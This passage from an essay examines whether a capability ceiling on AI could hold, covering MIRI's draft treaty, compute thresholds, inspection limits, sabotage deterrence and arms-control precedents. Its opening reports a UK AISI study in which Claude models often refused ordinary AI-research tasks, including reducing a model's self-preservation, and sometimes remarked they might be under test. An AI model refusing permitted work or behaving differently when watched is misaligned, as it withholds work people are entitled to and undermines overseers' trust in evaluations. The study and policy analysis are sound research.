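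Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did observe refusals in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants in a simulated AI company. A second AI played the user and invented the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant was asked to improve, change or monitor a model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself.

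Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused. Opus 4.1 did so much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. If fear of replacement had caused the refusals, they should have been more common when the assistant was working on itself. Overall they were not, though the comparison is imperfect because a different model could also replace the assistant. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused far more often when the research aimed to reduce a model's self-preservation or whistle-blowing, for example, than when it aimed to improve the model's mathematics.

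The models did sometimes object to training themselves. They said such work needed human approval and oversight, which suggests a concern for proper procedure more than for survival. In some cases the refusals were easy to overcome. When the models worked without a user, they occasionally complied after two or three automatic messages telling them to continue. In the institute's own work, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help alter some test transcripts until a researcher added a note explaining why the research mattered, although the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

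The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but the models sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. When reasoning before acting, the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent. The models could behave differently in a real AI company.

### One willing system

A developer whose model refuses to work on its successor can retrain it, argue with it or give the work to another model. GPT-5, for example, was available at the same time as the two reluctant Claude models. Reluctance could therefore act as a ceiling only if every capable model shared it and it was hard to train away. Developers have a strong incentive to prevent such reluctance, since a model that declines AI research is less useful to them.

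Salib acknowledges in a footnote that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but does not count it as self-improvement, because his argument concerns systems that act on their own goals. It does count for the question of a singularity, because an intelligence explosion needs AI that produces better AI, whether or not that AI wants the result or has anything to lose by it.

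As Chalmers pointed out, one AI+ willing to build a more capable successor might be enough to lead to superintelligence if it came first. If reluctant AI+ systems came first, they might be strong enough to control it and block that path. People will probably decide which kind comes first, because they will choose how to train it. A company racing its rivals is more likely to choose the willing kind.

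## Could a ceiling hold everywhere and for long enough?

A speed limit does some good even if a few drivers ignore it, but a ceiling on AI may do none if even one developer out of fifty ignores it and builds a superintelligence. Premise 4 of the argument from survival is therefore hard to satisfy, because the ceiling has to bind every developer able to exceed it, for as long as exceeding it would be dangerous.

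Suppose each of n capable builders has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the limit in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody breaks it within T years is then 0.99 to the power nT. Over ten years, that is 82 per cent for two builders, 45 per cent for eight and about one in 23,000 for a hundred. Real builders wouldn't be independent, since one that caught another cheating would probably cheat too, and good enforcement could push the yearly chance far below 1 per cent. But the chance that the limit holds falls exponentially as builders or years are added, so a limit that two countries could keep for a decade might have little chance among a hundred companies.

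### How many builders matter

The number of companies and people developing frontier AI is still small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, names eight frontier developers in its count of researchers, five American and three Chinese. It estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total. David Luan, who ran Amazon's research on general AI, thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

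Other developers are close behind. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; an earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real lag may be longer. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's four-month figure by a similar amount would give seven or eight months.

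Either way, if only the leaders stopped, the makers of open models could reach the same level within a year and then pass it. They might take longer than the lag suggests, because they could no longer learn from new closed models. But once they published a model, a rule on its developer would not bind the people who had downloaded it. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

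Money and chips keep most others out. According to the MIRI draft, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. The hardware for a 100-day training run follows from that:

| Size of training run | H100 chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 120 | $4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,200 | $37 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 12,000 | $365 million |
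| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 120,000 | $3.7 billion |

Many companies and most governments could afford the $365 million for a run near the size of today's largest, but they would also have to pay for the experiments that precede it. If experiments take nine-tenths of a developer's research computation, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, the whole project needs ten times as many chips as the final run alone, or ten times as long. It also needs some of those scarce researchers. A ceiling near today's frontier would therefore have to constrain perhaps a dozen companies and a few governments, while one at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to constrain anyone with a few million dollars and enough skill.

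### A treaty led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft chooses the lower level. Its main rules are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
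| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Allowed only at declared sites |

The ban starts at a thousandth of the computation that Aguirre's proposed cap would allow, and below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. MIRI wants a wide margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because algorithms would improve while governments negotiated. People could keep using existing models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

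Under the draft, every country would have 120 days to find and register its larger clusters. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve a monitored training run in writing before it could begin. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips.

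If one country suspected another, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. But each inspection would need a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, the two countries most able to break the treaty, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and offering asylum to whistleblowers, and both countries would be expected to keep spying.

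Under the draft, enforcement begins with sanctions and can end with "Protective Actions", in which countries could hack an illegal project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. The other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. A small country would probably believe such a threat. Carrying it out against the United States or China would risk a nuclear war, and once attacked, either country might retaliate despite its earlier promise not to.

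### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. Only a few companies make the specialised ones, and Aguirre expects governments to verify and enforce computing limits through them. Taiwan makes most AI chips and could not easily join a treaty as a state, but it might still accept inspections. It is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

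Chips already in use are harder to trace. Investigators could check sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and look for unusual power use. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size, is unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and thinks clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

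By these estimates, inspectors would probably notice a secret 10²⁶ FLOP run that finished in 100 days, because it would need about 12,000 chips. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would need about 120, which they might miss. Someone could even complete it in two years with the 16 chips that anyone may keep. The draft therefore sets its limit close to the point where inspectors would start to miss the hardware. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would allow more dangerous models.

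Inspectors have much less to look for when progress comes from algorithms, since a new training method can fit on a memory stick. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 10,000 chips to train would take 100 in a little over four years. A cheat could then use a data centre small enough to fit in an office instead of one that satellites can see. For this reason, MIRI wants to restrict research, although it says such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

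Officials would enforce restrictions on AI research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in organisations that used to do such research. This is feasible for 5,000 people, less so for the about 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences, and hopeless for the millions with basic technical knowledge. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but accepts that a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers might go undetected.

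Someone could also spread a training run across many small clusters. The draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, but an inspector who finds 16 chips in one building may have no way of knowing about the 16 in the next town. Slow connections between sites currently make such training inefficient. Chips that reported their own use would be a better safeguard, but MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a state. Manufacturers would then have to replace or modify the old chips.

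The draft also assumes that governments act before anyone trains a model able to do much of AI research by itself. Once such a model exists, limiting training would not be enough, because people could run many copies of it to find better algorithms. Inspectors would also have to check what people do with existing models, which MIRI says would take more invasive measures. AI already contributes a good deal to AI research in 2026, so there may not be much time left to use the less invasive ones.

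### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might enforce a ceiling on one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power could safely let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A government that discovered such a project would therefore try to sabotage it, and that threat would give other governments less reason to start one. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

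The sabotage would start covertly, with spies finding out how the project worked and hackers or blackmailed employees corrupting its data or parameters so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the builder could do little to prevent this. Above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

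Sabotage would change the incentives in a race because it hurts only the developer that races. Fear of a catastrophe that hurts everyone does little to restrain a developer whose rivals are racing anyway. Sabotage also doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could be sure the other had stopped.

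But saboteurs need good information too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, concludes that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's projects. The precedents it lists include Allied attacks on Germany's atomic programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage may only delay a determined government.

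Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest keeping data centres away from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 to preserve mutual deterrence. But companies have good reason to protect their data centres from hackers, and that protection also makes it harder for a foreign government to sabotage them covertly.

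Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Training runs often fail on their own, which helps hackers hide their attacks, but a builder that blames a bug won't learn to fear sabotage. Governments would have to make their readiness to attack well known while hiding the attacks themselves. They would also have to agree on what would justify an attack. A crash programme in the desert would be an obvious target, but AI systems could gradually take over research at a company whose data centres also serve millions of customers, with no clear point at which to attack.

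### An AI that enforces the limit

Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is a machine that would enforce the ceiling by blocking other superhuman systems until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system, so a more capable ordinary system would probably exist first.

The objection looks stronger now that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. If the nanny's restrictions added a year to the work, its builders would need a lead of more than a year over everyone else. Chalmers warned that even if most of the world joined the project, one breakaway group could leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried.

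A treaty could give the nanny's builders a lead by holding everyone else back, but it would have to work by itself until the nanny was finished, which is the hardest part. The builders would also have to go above the ceiling to enforce it. They would cause the disaster they wanted to prevent unless they could make the nanny safe, and doing that would solve much of the problem that made a ceiling necessary.

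An AI without superhuman intelligence could still help. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complied. A country might admit such an inspector even if it would refuse a foreign official, who could remember what he saw. But both countries would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and it could not inspect undeclared sites.

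### Earlier attempts at restraint

Governments and scientists have held back from other technologies, with mixed success. The closest warning comes from biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

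Cheating on the bioweapons ban was attractive because it was easy to hide. A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. AI research has the same problem, since work that improves a medical assistant may also improve an AI that does AI research. Large training runs are easier to detect than fermentation tanks, at least while they need thousands of chips. But the world survived nearly two decades of Soviet cheating because stockpiled weapons do no harm until someone uses them or they leak, whereas a secret superintelligence might do harm without anyone deciding to use it.

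Nuclear tests are much harder to hide. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where fallout and other signals would reveal a test. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small explosions from earthquakes. For AI, banning only what can be detected would mean restricting the largest data centres and leaving small clusters and algorithms alone.

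A later treaty cited in MIRI's draft, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, is more like a compute cap because it limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Other countries had to estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic waves, and during the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better measurements. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because a training run produces no seismic waves for other countries to measure, and the number of operations is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

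The test bans also required smaller sacrifices than a ceiling on AI would, because countries that stopped testing kept their bombs and gave up little of their power. France and China never signed the 1963 treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere afterwards, which spread fallout but did not defeat the treaty's purpose. Similarly, people generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. Four exceptions among nearly 200 countries is a good record for nuclear weapons, but a single exception could defeat a ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence.

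Professional disapproval has helped limit human germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on, but has not prevented it entirely. Many countries prohibit it, and most scientists who could try it have not. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Colleagues around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He had kept the work quiet but revealed it himself because he wanted recognition. A company that secretly built a superior AI could profit from it without telling anyone how it was made.

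The rewards differ too. Parents can often avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by having doctors test and select embryos, so most clinics lose little by not editing them, and no army depends on the technique. An AI developer that stops may lose customers to a rival, and a government that stops may fear losing a war. The embryo-editing case also shows that professional norms don't stop everyone, since one small team broke this one, though the consequences were limited to a few children.

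### Where governments stood in late 2026

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence showed that tens of thousands of people would support a prohibition, but the statement was not binding. MIRI conceded that year that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

In September 2026, China and the US agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the talks and had already held the first session. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. President Trump called the subject "super intelligence", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it respected the American wording.

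In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next stage to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, says both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session.

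None of the announced topics is a limit on how capable AI may become. The American government did not want one. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the country's lead, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). China favours a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, but that position concerns who should make the rules, not how strict they should be.

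Even for the warning channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to pass on, as the consultant Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have something to lose by stopping.

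The talks could still matter later. MIRI proposes to build up to its treaty in stages, starting with measures that increase openness and confidence, and an incident channel is one such measure. The channel could also make sabotage less likely to start a war, since a government whose power station failed could ask whether a runaway AI was responsible before it blamed an enemy. But letting Chinese inspectors approve American training runs would go far beyond reporting accidents, and neither government had proposed it.

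### A permanent ceiling or a delay

None of these proposals is for a permanent ceiling. MIRI's treaty might last for decades, but governments could lift it once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and could prevent misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff they describe is not meant to last for decades. Goertzel's nanny would operate only until people knew more, and Aguirre leaves open building more powerful systems after people have learned to do so safely. If any of these plans worked as intended, it would postpone a singularity without ruling one out.

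A permanent ceiling would be far harder to keep. In the earlier example, two builders that each had a 1 per cent chance of cheating in any year had an 82 per cent chance of keeping the limit for a decade, but their chance of keeping it for a century is 13 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a century, each would have to hold its yearly risk to about a third of 1 per cent through changes of government, war scares and improvements in chips, and no arms control treaty has yet had to be that reliable for that long.

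Even a temporary delay could achieve a good deal. Researchers could study how to control existing models before anyone built more dangerous ones. Governments could prepare for unemployment and for the power that advanced AI might give to a few people. MIRI thinks these problems would take years to address even if alignment turned out to be easy. It thinks a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but it would not rely on five years being enough.

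MIRI doubts that AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. Some companies hope to automate this work, but MIRI complains that they have not published detailed plans.

Waiting also has dangers. Better chips and algorithms would allow a faster restart, and secret projects would have longer to catch up. A government that suspected such a project might abandon the treaty to build superintelligence first. The best use of the early years may therefore be to improve inspections. If engineers developed chips that reliably reported their own use, governments would have less reason to suspect one another and could extend the pause. Without such chips, cheating would become easier to hide each year as algorithms improved.
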